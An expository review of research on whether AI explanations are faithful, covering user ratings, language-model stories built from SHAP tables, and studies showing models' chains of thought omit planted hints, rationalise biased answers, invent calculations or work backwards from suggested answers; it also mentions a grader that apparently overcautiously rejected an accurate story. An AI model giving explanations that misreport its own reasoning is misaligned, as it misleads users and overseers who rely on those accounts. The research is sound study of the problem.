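A user who rates an AI system's explanation can usually rely only on the input, the output, the explanation and her own knowledge. But faithfulness also depends on the computation, which she can't see. If one version of the arthropod program counts legs and another counts wings, both can label a picture "spider" with the explanation "because it has eight legs". The user sees the same thing each time, so she has no reason to rate the two explanations differently, even on a statement such as "This explanation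 is true of the program".

The loan applicant is in the same position. She would probably agree that the lender's explanation, which cites debt and a missed payment, seems complete, has enough detail and is useful to her goals, because nothing she has read mentions her postcode.

Ratings might still track faithfulness indirectly, either because unfaithful explanations tend to look worse or because users see enough of a system's outputs to notice when an explanation doesn't fit them. Several experiments give some idea of how often this happens.

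### Explanations without information

A *placebic explanation* has the form of an explanation but gives no information about the reasons. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes the 1978 experiment behind the idea, by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when given the placebic reason "because I have to make copies". With a bigger request, people were more likely to agree if the reason was informative.

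Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect with a nutrition app. They asked 30 people, all with a background in IT, to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad. One group got no explanations, and another got placebic ones, for instance that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third group learned that the app used the details to calculate her calorie and nutritional needs.

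When people rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the app was trustworthy, the median was 4 with either kind of explanation and 3 without any. Placebic and real explanations had the same median ratings on six of the eight questions about trust and understanding. But on the most direct question, whether people trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, the median was 5 with real explanations and 4 with placebic ones. The app recommended a salad for lunch even though the mother disliked it. Four of the ten people in each explanation group chose the salad, but nobody in the group without explanations did.

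These groups are too small to support firm conclusions, and Eiband and colleagues only describe the results. The app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so even the "real" explanations described a calculation that never took place. The study therefore compares informative text with empty text and provides no evidence about faithfulness.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger experiment with 189 people. Participants chose when imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the public pension, to receive the most money in total. They practised on ten cases, seeing the right answer after each, then took a test on ten more without help. During practice, a third of them also read placebic explanations, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. Another third read informative ones, for example that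 this person would live a long time and so should claim later to get higher monthly payments.

In the test, the average error was 2.52 years after informative explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 with no explanations. The error after informative explanations was significantly lower than after placebic ones, but not significantly lower than with no explanations (p = .07). But people earned significantly larger bonuses after informative explanations than in either of the other conditions.

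Both kinds of explanation left people equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Shymanski and colleagues wrote their own satisfaction questions, though, and two of the three were about enjoying the agent or working with it. When people rated how much the explanations had helped them, the informative ones scored slightly higher. The difference wasn't significant, but the researchers couldn't show that the ratings were equal either. The experiment is good evidence that people can like an agent just as much when it teaches them less, but weaker evidence that they can't tell when an explanation is empty.

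Technical language may make this harder to notice. In nine experiments on scientific explanations with 6,698 people, Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, found that readers assume jargon fills the gaps in a poor explanation. One circular explanation of why some sweets give off light when crushed was that crushing them can result in visible light. Adding that "charged leptons collide" made explanations like this more satisfying but no easier to understand. Even invented technical terms had this effect on circular explanations, but jargon didn't make complete ones more satisfying. These experiments weren't about AI, but a phrase like "the algorithm takes them into account" might work in the same way.

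### Explanations that are wrong

A placebic explanation is usually true but leaves out almost everything. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested explanations that misstated what a model had used. They analysed responses from 286 people who decided whether 15 tweets were offensive, first alone and then with the help of one of three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Some participants also saw four words highlighted in each tweet, either the ones that had most influenced the classifier or a random selection.

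The researchers first checked that the two kinds of highlight differed in faithfulness by running each classifier on the highlighted words alone. With the influential words, the most accurate classifier gave the same label as for the whole tweet 98% of the time. With random words, it did so 74% of the time. After the task, participants filled in a trust questionnaire with 19 statements about matters such as the system's reliability and predictability. These were the average ratings:

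| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Ratings can sometimes detect unfaithful explanations. Highlighting random words significantly reduced trust when the classifier was 76% accurate, but when it was 97% accurate, people gave the same ratings whether the highlighted words were random or influential.

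Highlights of random words should be easy to recognize as unfaithful because they look senseless. Papenmeier and colleagues left open whether people would accept highlights that make sense to a human but don't reflect the model. This case matters more for human-like explanations, because they are designed to make sense.

The classifier's accuracy affected ratings more than the faithfulness of the highlights did. The classifier with 3% accuracy always gave the opposite label to the one with 97% accuracy, so the two were equally predictable, and highlights of influential words were about equally faithful for both. Yet when shown those highlights, people rated their understanding at 3.9 out of 5 for the accurate classifier and 2.5 for the inaccurate one. Trust ratings mostly concern the system rather than the explanation, so someone may be right to trust an accurate model whose explanations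 are unfaithful.

People's ratings didn't always match their behaviour either. Users of the 97%-accurate classifier reported the same trust with both kinds of highlight. But when they had the right answer and the classifier was wrong, they switched to its label 36% of the time with the influential words highlighted and 17% of the time with random words highlighted. So a faithful explanation may have made them more likely to accept a mistake. This comparison is shaky because the classifier made so few mistakes that each person had only about one chance to be misled.

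*My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, tested explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. Participants judged whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Those who got such an explanation were less likely to follow the AI than those who got none, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation doesn't always persuade. But a faithful explanation might have had the same effect, so the result doesn't show that anyone noticed the unfaithfulness.

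For a master's thesis, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) asked eight participants to rate the faithfulness of explanations for 100 hate-speech classifications. Their ratings had almost no correlation with the thesis's measure of true faithfulness (all correlations were below 0.03). But that measure was based on the words that a dataset lists as the reasons for each label, and a model may have used other words. The more useful finding is that participants trusted the explanations almost as much when the classification was wrong as when it was right.

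### Agreement with what people already believe

Raters who can't see the computation may judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations were less meaningful to humans.

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, separated the effect of faithfulness from the effect of agreement with prior knowledge. In their main task, 22 doctors and 22 computer science students looked at chest X-rays showing either pneumonia or air around the lung. For each X-ray, an imaginary AI model came with an explanation that highlighted either the medically relevant area or an irrelevant one. Participants also saw a score for how well the explanation matched the model on similar inputs,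 which was either very high or very low. They then recommended or rejected the model on a scale from −2 to +2. The table shows how much each difference raised the average recommendation:

| Difference between explanations | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant instead of irrelevant area, when the score was high | 1.81 | 0.23 |
| Relevant instead of irrelevant area, when the score was low | 1.11 | 0 |
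| High instead of low score, when the area was relevant | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| High instead of low score, when the area was irrelevant | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The doctors' reactions in the first row were reasonable. If a faithful explanation highlights an irrelevant area, the model is using the wrong evidence and they should reject it. The second row is more worrying because the doctors were still significantly more favourable when the highlights matched their medical knowledge, even though a low score means that the highlights reveal little about the model. One participant's stated criterion was "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", which an unfaithful explanation can't show.

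Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the students hardly reacted to the score. The evidence is slightly stronger in a similar task about butterflies, where the doctors were the laypeople and one of the two comparisons was significant. The experiment also doesn't show that laypeople can recognise a faithful explanation, because the researchers gave them the score, which users of real systems usually don't have.

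People may even prefer an explanation that has nothing to do with a model. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, showed people questions about short texts and answers supposedly from an AI system, and asked whether each answer was right. Some participants saw the words selected by one of two common attribution methods. Others saw words that people in an earlier study had highlighted to justify an answer, but the researchers told them the highlights came from the AI. Participants found the human highlights significantly more helpful than either method's, but the different kinds of highlight scored similarly on Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale.

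Pafla and colleagues suspect that people compare the highlights with the words they would have chosen. The researchers noticed themselves doing this while preparing the study. They were pleased when an attribution method highlighted the words they expected and disappointed when it didn't.

### Ratings and performance

Of the 136 participants in that study, 106 saw highlights or written explanations. Among these, people who reported more satisfaction or trust tended to be worse at judging whether the answers were correct. The correlation with accuracy was −0.25 for satisfaction and −0.38 for trust. These figures partly reflect the design, because half of the answers were wrong. Across the whole study, participants accepted 95% of the right answers but also 48% of the wrong ones, so more suspicious participants had an advantage. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, someone who accepted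 every answer would have scored 95%, and trust might have gone with better performance.

Shymanski and colleagues found the opposite relationship. People who rated the pension explanations as more helpful made smaller errors in the test. But participants gave their ratings after seeing their results, so doing well may have made them think more highly of the explanations. A high rating can therefore go with good or bad performance, and neither pattern shows that the explanation was faithful.

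In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. Their participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Before and after studying explanations from one of five methods, the students predicted how a model would classify film reviews, or whether it would estimate a person's income at more than $50,000. They also rated how well the explanations revealed the model's reasons.

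The ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped people predict the effect of changing an input. A method that combined the other four got some of the best ratings, but on the income task it improved people's accuracy by only 0.33 percentage points, compared with 11.25 for LIME. A weakness of this evidence is that most of the methods had no clear effect on accuracy, so there may have been few helpful explanations for the ratings to identify.

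According to Shymanski and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) argue that neither ratings nor tests of people's mental models, such as asking people to predict a model's outputs, predict well how people and AI will perform together, so researchers should measure joint performance directly. This makes sense if the goal is better decisions, but joint performance doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation shows.

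### What to measure besides satisfaction

Hoffman and colleagues offered their satisfaction scale as one of several measures, not as a test of faithfulness. The others cover the quality of the explanation, users' mental models, their curiosity, their trust and reliance, and the performance of people and AI together. They wrote a separate checklist for explanation quality, meant for researchers who had not built the system. They hypothesise that satisfying explanations give users better mental models, which then lead to appropriate trust and better performance. Researchers can test that only by measuring each of these separately.

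Satisfaction is also worth measuring, because a faithful explanation is no use to people who find it confusing and ignore it. A low rating is a good reason to rewrite the explanation. Automatic scores can't replace users' opinions here. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) finds that automatic scores of explanation quality correlate only weakly with human ratings in the few studies that compare them. But a high rating isn't evidence that an explanation is true, and researchers who choose between methods by ratings alone may end up with the persuasive explanations that Herman warned about.

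Researchers have to check faithfulness against the model itself, as Papenmeier and colleagues did before showing anyone their highlights. Different tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results. Researchers can then test whether users can predict the model's outputs for new inputs, and whether they make better decisions both when the model is right and when it is wrong. Eiband and colleagues suggest including a group that gets placebic explanations. If the real explanations do better, the extra benefit must come from their content.

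To find out what the satisfaction scale can detect, researchers would also need false explanations that match the true ones in length and style. For example, if a model refused loans mainly because of postcode and debt, researchers could give some applicants those reasons and tell others that the main reasons were debt and a missed payment. If both groups gave similar ratings, the ratings would not show which explanation was faithful. The false explanation might even get higher ratings, since people expect lenders to care about missed payments.

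Many researchers still rely mainly on ratings. Shymanski and colleagues cite one review in which a large portion of the literature evaluated user satisfaction through questionnaires and interviews. Another review they cite found that many studies of XAI methods relied heavily on subjective measures, and many others didn't test their explanations on users at all. Pafla and colleagues describe a meta-review that started with hundreds of studies but found only nine suitable, partly because studies had to measure how people performed without AI. In those nine, adding explanations to AI output did not significantly improve how accurately people classified things.

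## What happens when a language model turns feature attributions into a story?

Few people can make sense of a table of SHAP values, so some developers now have a language model rewrite the table as a short story. Readers like these stories, and the best language models copy the numbers almost perfectly. But the stories often include reasons that weren't in the table, and the usual checks can't show whether those reasons are true of the model being explained.

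### From a table to a story

The process starts with a predictive model, such as one that scores loan applications. SHAP calculates how much each feature raised or lowered the model's output. Software then keeps the few features with the largest effects and puts them into a prompt with their values, a description of the data and instructions. A language model uses this prompt to write the story.

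Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences. In a survey, 66 laypeople found the stories convincing 93% of the time, and 36 data scientists 78% of the time. In another survey, 68 people answered questions about a credit-scoring model, sometimes with a story and sometimes with a SHAP chart. With a story, 84% picked the best one-sentence summary of a decision, compared with 34% with a chart. They also did better with a story at predicting the effect of changing two features (65% versus 49%), but not significantly better on the other two questions. The large gap on the summary question may be partly because the researchers had told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary. On each of four measures, such as ease of use, between 72% and 85% of people preferred the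 stories.

In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) let developers choose the style by writing a few sample stories for GPT-4o to imitate. In an earlier pilot study by some of the *Explingo* researchers, participants preferred stories to SHAP charts on several measures, according to Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) in *How good is my story?* But imitating a style seems to make the stories less accurate. Another copy of GPT-4o graded stories written without samples 4 out of 4 for accuracy and 2.5 for style. With one handwritten sample, style rose to 3.6 and accuracy fell to 3.3.

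### Three ways to get it wrong

Suppose a language model receives the refused loan applicant's three losses: 8 points for her postcode, 5 for debt and 3 for a missed payment. The story it writes from them could go wrong in several ways.

| Sentence in the story | Problem | Result of comparing it with the table |
|---|---|---|
| "We refused you because of your debt and a missed payment." | Omission | The postcode is missing |
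| "Your debt improved your score by 5 points." | Wrong direction | The table has −5 |
| "Your postcode cost you 8 points because people in your area often move house." | Invented reason | No error |

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated this comparison. A second language model reads the story without seeing the SHAP values and lists each feature's rank, direction and value. A program then compares the list with the table and calculates a separate score for each of the three:

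accuracy = (number of features the story gets right) / (number of features for which it gives the information)

A story that gives only one value, correctly, therefore scores 100% for values, so researchers have to count missing features separately.

With detailed instructions, the four language models in the 2024 study got 96–99% of directions and values right, and 82–93% of ranks. The researchers' handwritten stories were about as accurate, with 97% of directions, 93–95% of values and 94–97% of ranks right.

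Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five models on 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. The prompt gave the three most important features for each decision:

| Language model | Values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct | Top three features mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
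| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.9% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 97.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 94.3% |

These are averages per feature, but one reversed direction can mislead the reader of a whole story. Based on these averages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed a direction in at most about 4% of its stories, while GPT-4o mini did so in at least 29%.

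In 86% of the cases where the language model reversed a feature's direction, it presented something that had counted in a person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. For example, the model that predicted whether Saudi employees would leave their jobs always counted one to five years of experience in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 stories, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". More women than men had one to five years of experience, so the stories gave the correct direction for the most important feature for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

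Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues produced this kind of error deliberately by reversing every direction in the SHAP table, so that scoring goals, for instance, seemed to hurt a football team's chance of having the man of the match. The language models changed 15–31% of the directions back. A predictive model can learn a pattern that makes no sense, and an explanation should reveal it. LIME exposed a faulty text classifier by listing the word "Posting" as evidence of atheism, and a language model that replaced that word with something more sensible would have hidden the fault.

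The table of results counts only the three features in the prompt, which makes omissions look rare. The stories mentioned between 2.5% and 14% of the other features, depending on the language model. Under a length limit, additions also leave less room for other features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that their race and gender had played no part in the decision, and these disclaimers used up some of the 250-word limit. The stories for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the other features when the prompt included race, and 28.0% when it didn't.

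### Reasons that were never in the table

The sentence about people moving house passes the check because the table has no column for reasons. The lender's model subtracts 8 points for the postcode, and nothing in it represents moving house. The language model had no evidence for this reason, which might explain why the lender's past data led to the 8-point deduction or might be false.

GPT-4o mini's claim about stability and commitment failed the check only because it also got the direction of the effect wrong. If short experience had counted against employees in the predictive model, the same claim would have passed, with no more evidence to support it.

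Stories about counterfactuals have the same problem. Martens and colleagues used an image classifier that mistook a lighthouse for a missile but changed its answer when they blurred a cloud. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. The blurring shows that the cloud affected the answer, but not that the classifier treated it as a trail.

Language models often add reasons because researchers ask for them. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues instructed theirs to suggest why each feature could have had its effect. They call these suggestions *assumptions* and assess them for plausibility, not faithfulness. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) argue that an explanation should be a connected story with causes and effects, because a bare list of features leaves readers to work out the story.

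The language model can also invent connections between the features. In the story Cedro and Martens give as an example, the predictive model "starts by looking at" the size of a loan, then the applicant's age eases the concern, and renting "further softens" it. The direction of each feature's effect matches its SHAP value, but SHAP averages over every order of the features, so it gives no evidence that the model considered them in this order.

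Even without a story, people may read too much into an attribution. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss? (2022)* gives the example of a model that predicts a higher risk of long-term unemployment for people aged 56 and over. Readers are likely to conclude that age causes long-term unemployment, even though SHAP describes only the model's prediction. A story that supplies a reason, such as employers' attitudes to older workers, would probably strengthen that impression.

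Readers seem to like invented reasons because they make a surprising output understandable. Martens and colleagues also had GPT-4 explain the image classifier's mistakes without information about which part of the picture had mattered. In 67% of responses, people found its story at least as convincing as their own, compared with 75% when GPT-4 had the counterfactual. So most of the appeal didn't depend on information about what had changed the classifier's answer. However, five of the data scientists objected that the SHAP stories made assumptions that weren't necessarily correct, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts".

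Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect unreasonable assumptions with *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text of *N* words or word fragments:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

Each *p* is the probability that the language model gives to the next word or fragment. The researchers rewrote 47 assumptions to make them unreasonable, and perplexity rose for all but five. But it didn't rise consistently for the stories written from reversed tables, and it fell for two of the four language models. The researchers suspect the language models had made the nonsense sound plausible.

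A better measure of plausibility wouldn't solve the problem. "A high income shows stability" may be a reasonable claim about people and still have nothing to do with why a model gives points for income. When a model has learned a senseless pattern, the true explanation may be the least plausible one.

The lender can test some added reasons on the predictive model itself. For example, removing the missed payment and running the model again could disprove the claim that debt mattered because it led to a missed payment. But rerunning the model cannot show whether people in one postcode move house more often.

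### Safeguards

According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, Serafim and colleagues (2025) also noted that language models can distort faithful explanations by over-interpreting, omitting or inventing causal claims. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend constrained prompts, structured output and a verification step, but don't test them.

Better prompts help, but they don't guarantee a faithful story. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues replaced a short prompt with detailed instructions, the share of correct directions rose from 77–92% to 96–99%. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a language model the four main factors in a credit decision and told it to write two or three sentences without numbers. In one case they audited, it reversed the direction of three of the four factors. That model was very small (2.7 billion parameters), so this single case doesn't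 show how often larger ones fail. But larger models can also ignore instructions. Van den Bulck and colleagues told language models in the prompt that the predictive model hadn't used students' health, yet Mistral Large and the two small models sometimes cited it as a reason.

Structured output requires the language model to fill in fixed fields, such as a feature's name, direction and value. A program can easily check those fields or fill them in itself. But if the output also has a free-text field, the model can invent a reason there.

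A second language model can catch many of the remaining numerical errors. In He and Martens (2026), *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, one language model extracts the claims from a story, a program compares them with the SHAP table, and the model that wrote the story revises it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful stories by 90%. However, the system checks only rank, direction and value, so it can label a story full of invented reasons "100% faithful to the SHAP table".

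The checker can also be wrong. Explingo's grader agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 test stories, but it rejected an accurate story in which having no odour made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training had made GPT-4o overcautious. They suggest showing users the original chart whenever a story gets a low grade, so that a user would lose only the readable story if the grader wrongly rejected it. Extracting claims one by one also produces errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found mistakes in six.

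None of these systems removes invented reasons, but a developer could remove them with the same tools. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' software already lists the assumption attached to each feature, so a program could delete each assumption or label it as a guess. The story would probably be less satisfying, and readers might still make up their own reasons, but they would be less likely to mistake a language model's guess for the lender's reason.

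### Errors in the table itself

All these checks compare the story with the attributions, not with the predictive model. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that they assume the SHAP table is correct. If it isn't, even an accurate story repeats its errors in language that more people will understand and believe.

Pratama and Tseng found that, for their credit model, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but agreed only weakly on the order. A story that begins with "the most important factor" may therefore name a different factor depending on which method was used.

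The choice of comparison matters just as much. If the lender compares the applicant with her neighbour, who has the same postcode, the postcode's attribution is 0. A language model could then retell the attributions perfectly, and she still wouldn't learn that her postcode lowered her score the most.

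## Do language models name what actually drove their answers?

A program can check a language model's account of a SHAP table against the table itself, but there is no such table to check when the model explains its own answer. Researchers therefore add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the addition. Models have often left it out and given other reasons.

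### Planting a cause

Suppose a language model approves a loan application. A researcher then submits the same application with one extra line, "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one", and the model refuses it. The extra line probably caused the refusal, although a model can also give different answers to the same prompt. If the model explains the refusal by citing only the applicant's debts, it has probably left out what changed its decision.

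Researchers repeat this over many questions and calculate a rate:

disclosure rate = (switches to the hinted answer where the explanation mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the example multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the right option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

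In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models trained to reason at length before answering. Their prompts gave away an answer, for instance by stating "the answer is C". According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. But Chua and Evans found that R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's reasoning training. The difference between R1's two scores suggests that the rate depends heavily on which hints are used. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is now.

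A disclosure rate covers only the cases where a hint changed the answer, so a rate of 25% doesn't mean that 75% of a model's explanations are unfaithful. A high rate doesn't show that explanations are faithful either, because an explanation can mention the hint and still get everything else wrong.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

People rarely plant hints in their own questions, so a model's explanations might be more faithful in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful explanations without adding anything to the prompt. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A, so one answer in each pair should be yes and the other no.

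Researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no 198 times out of 200. In one response, it argued that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. By the same argument, the salt flat is south of the river. But when they asked whether it is, the model answered no 126 times out of 200. It now argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument might convince someone who saw only one question.

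To avoid counting ordinary mistakes, Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair of questions only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean generally towards yes or towards no on that type of question. And it had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning.

| Model | Share of pairs flagged as unfaithful |
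|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not mention most hints in Chen and colleagues' study, had only two flagged pairs here. The results are compatible because the hint test counts only answers that an outside influence has already changed, whereas this test counts every pair, including many that the model got right. A model may rarely be influenced in ordinary use but often fail to disclose the influence when it is.

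The researchers think the models lean towards an answer first and then look for arguments. They acknowledge that changing the order of the question might instead make a model recall different facts, which then lead it to a different answer. In that case, each explanation might be faithful. But they found that the leaning is partly detectable inside the models before any reasoning begins, and that models sometimes kept their facts the same for one question but altered them for the other.

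### Looking inside a model

Both tests compare only a model's inputs and outputs. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, traced some of the computation in between as Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, added 36 and 59. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the model followed two paths at once. One estimated the total as roughly 92. The other found only the last digit, using a kind of memorised lookup table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

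When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The first step partly resembles the lookup path, but the researchers traced nothing that matches the carrying. Anthropic cautions that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact. So the trace is strong evidence that the model's description left out the rough estimate, but weaker evidence that no carrying took place.

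The model had already answered in one word, so its description was an explanation after the fact, not a chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues also traced chains of thought, with mixed results. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it would find the square root of 64, and the trace showed that it did. In another case, it was asked for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily work out. It wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one.

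In another version of the cosine problem, the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5 to get the final answer, so it worked backwards, divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the prompt suggested a different answer, the model changed its working to match, so the suggested answer determined the derivation that appeared to produce it.

### Misleading or merely incomplete?

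Leaving a rough estimate out of an explanation seems less serious than making up the value of a cosine. Barez and colleagues try to separate these cases with four criteria for a faithful chain of thought. They don't expect it to state every internal calculation, and they accept the argument that an idealised account can still give real understanding.

Two of the criteria concern the link between the written steps and the answer. *Causal relevance* means that replacing any step with its opposite would change the answer. *Causal dependence* means that the answer comes from the written steps. For example, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. It correctly works out that the third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. But if the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy the 32 without mentioning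 the source. Its answer then doesn't depend on the steps it wrote.

The other two criteria are completeness and soundness. Barez and colleagues use "soundness" to mean that the reasoning is correct by the standards of its field, such as logic or law, rather than that the explanation is true of the model. They call all four criteria necessary, but they also write that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly. The second position makes more sense, since a faithful explanation has to report the model's reasoning even when it is bad.

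The criteria also help classify *silent error correction*, a failure whose description Barez and colleagues credit partly to Arcuschin and colleagues. A model might write that the third side of a triangle is 16 cm, then add 13 cm in the next step and get the correct perimeter of 30 cm. Following the written steps would give 33 cm, so the model must have used some computation that it didn't write down.

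| Failure | Example | How to detect it | How Barez and colleagues judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalising a biased answer | Arguing for B because the right answer was always B | Change the prompt and compare the answers | Actively misleading |
| Silent error correction | Writing 16 cm, then adding 13 cm | Read the steps closely | Partially useful, since the answer is right but the route may be wrong |
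| Hidden shortcut | Using a lookup table for 36 + 59 | Inspect the model's internal computation | Incomplete but not false |

The category in the last row is too lenient for the addition example. A model that said only "6 and 9 make 15, so the answer ends in 5" would be giving an incomplete explanation. But Claude also claimed to have carried the 1, and if it didn't, its explanation was false as well as incomplete. The category fits better when the written steps contributed to the answer but something else did too.

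How much this matters depends on how much people rely on chains of thought. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned the technique in their abstracts, and used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from them. GPT-4o classified 21.7% of the papers as treating the chain of thought as a true account of the model's computation and building a method or safety argument on it. Another 15.2% presented the chain to people as an explanation but didn't build anything on it. The first group's share did not decline over the period.

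Reliance seemed to be more common in fields where mistakes can do serious harm. It appeared in 14 of 35 medical papers (40%) and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous systems (38%), though in only 3 of 13 on law and finance (23%). These groups are small, and reclassifying four medical papers would change the medical figure by 11 percentage points. The survey also covers research papers, not products in use. Still, it shows that many researchers treat a chain of thought as more than a way to get better answers.

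### Why the explanations go wrong

One proposed cause of unfaithful explanations is that language models compute in parallel but write one word at a time. To work out 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer, recognise the eight times table and do the division, all at once. Barez and colleagues argue that a single line of reasoning can describe at most one of these routes. One route can also substitute for another, so deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12 may leave the answer unchanged. Much of the evidence comes from small models.

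Parallel computation explains why a model leaves steps out of its explanation better than it explains why a model makes steps up. Claude's two paths for adding 36 and 59 ran in parallel, but a couple of sentences can describe both. A model with a good record of those paths would not need to mention carrying.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, suggest that a chain of thought isn't really a description at all. They compare the model to someone who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses their memory every ten seconds. Each time, the person can read the board, think, and add one word. The model works in much the same way. If *S* is the text so far and *M* is the model, then:

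next *S* = *S* followed by *M*(*S*)

The person would write down whatever they needed to continue, which might not make sense to anyone else. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first is a sum of products of earlier ones, so 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. Someone calculating 42 needs the first five numbers on the board, but an onlooker couldn't tell from those numbers how to combine them. The person could even add 10 to every number they wrote and subtract it again when reading. The board would then show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and the method would still work.

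This shows that a chain of thought can be essential to an answer without explaining it, but not that models write in a private code. Levy and colleagues go further and claim that reasoning text isn't a faithful explanation, but text that serves as working memory can also be accurate, as Claude's working for the square root of 0.64 seems to show.

Training is the second possible cause. Anthropic suggests that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide. That would explain why the model describes carrying, since people usually do. Later in training, developers often reward models for responses that people like, which could favour convincing explanations over accurate ones.

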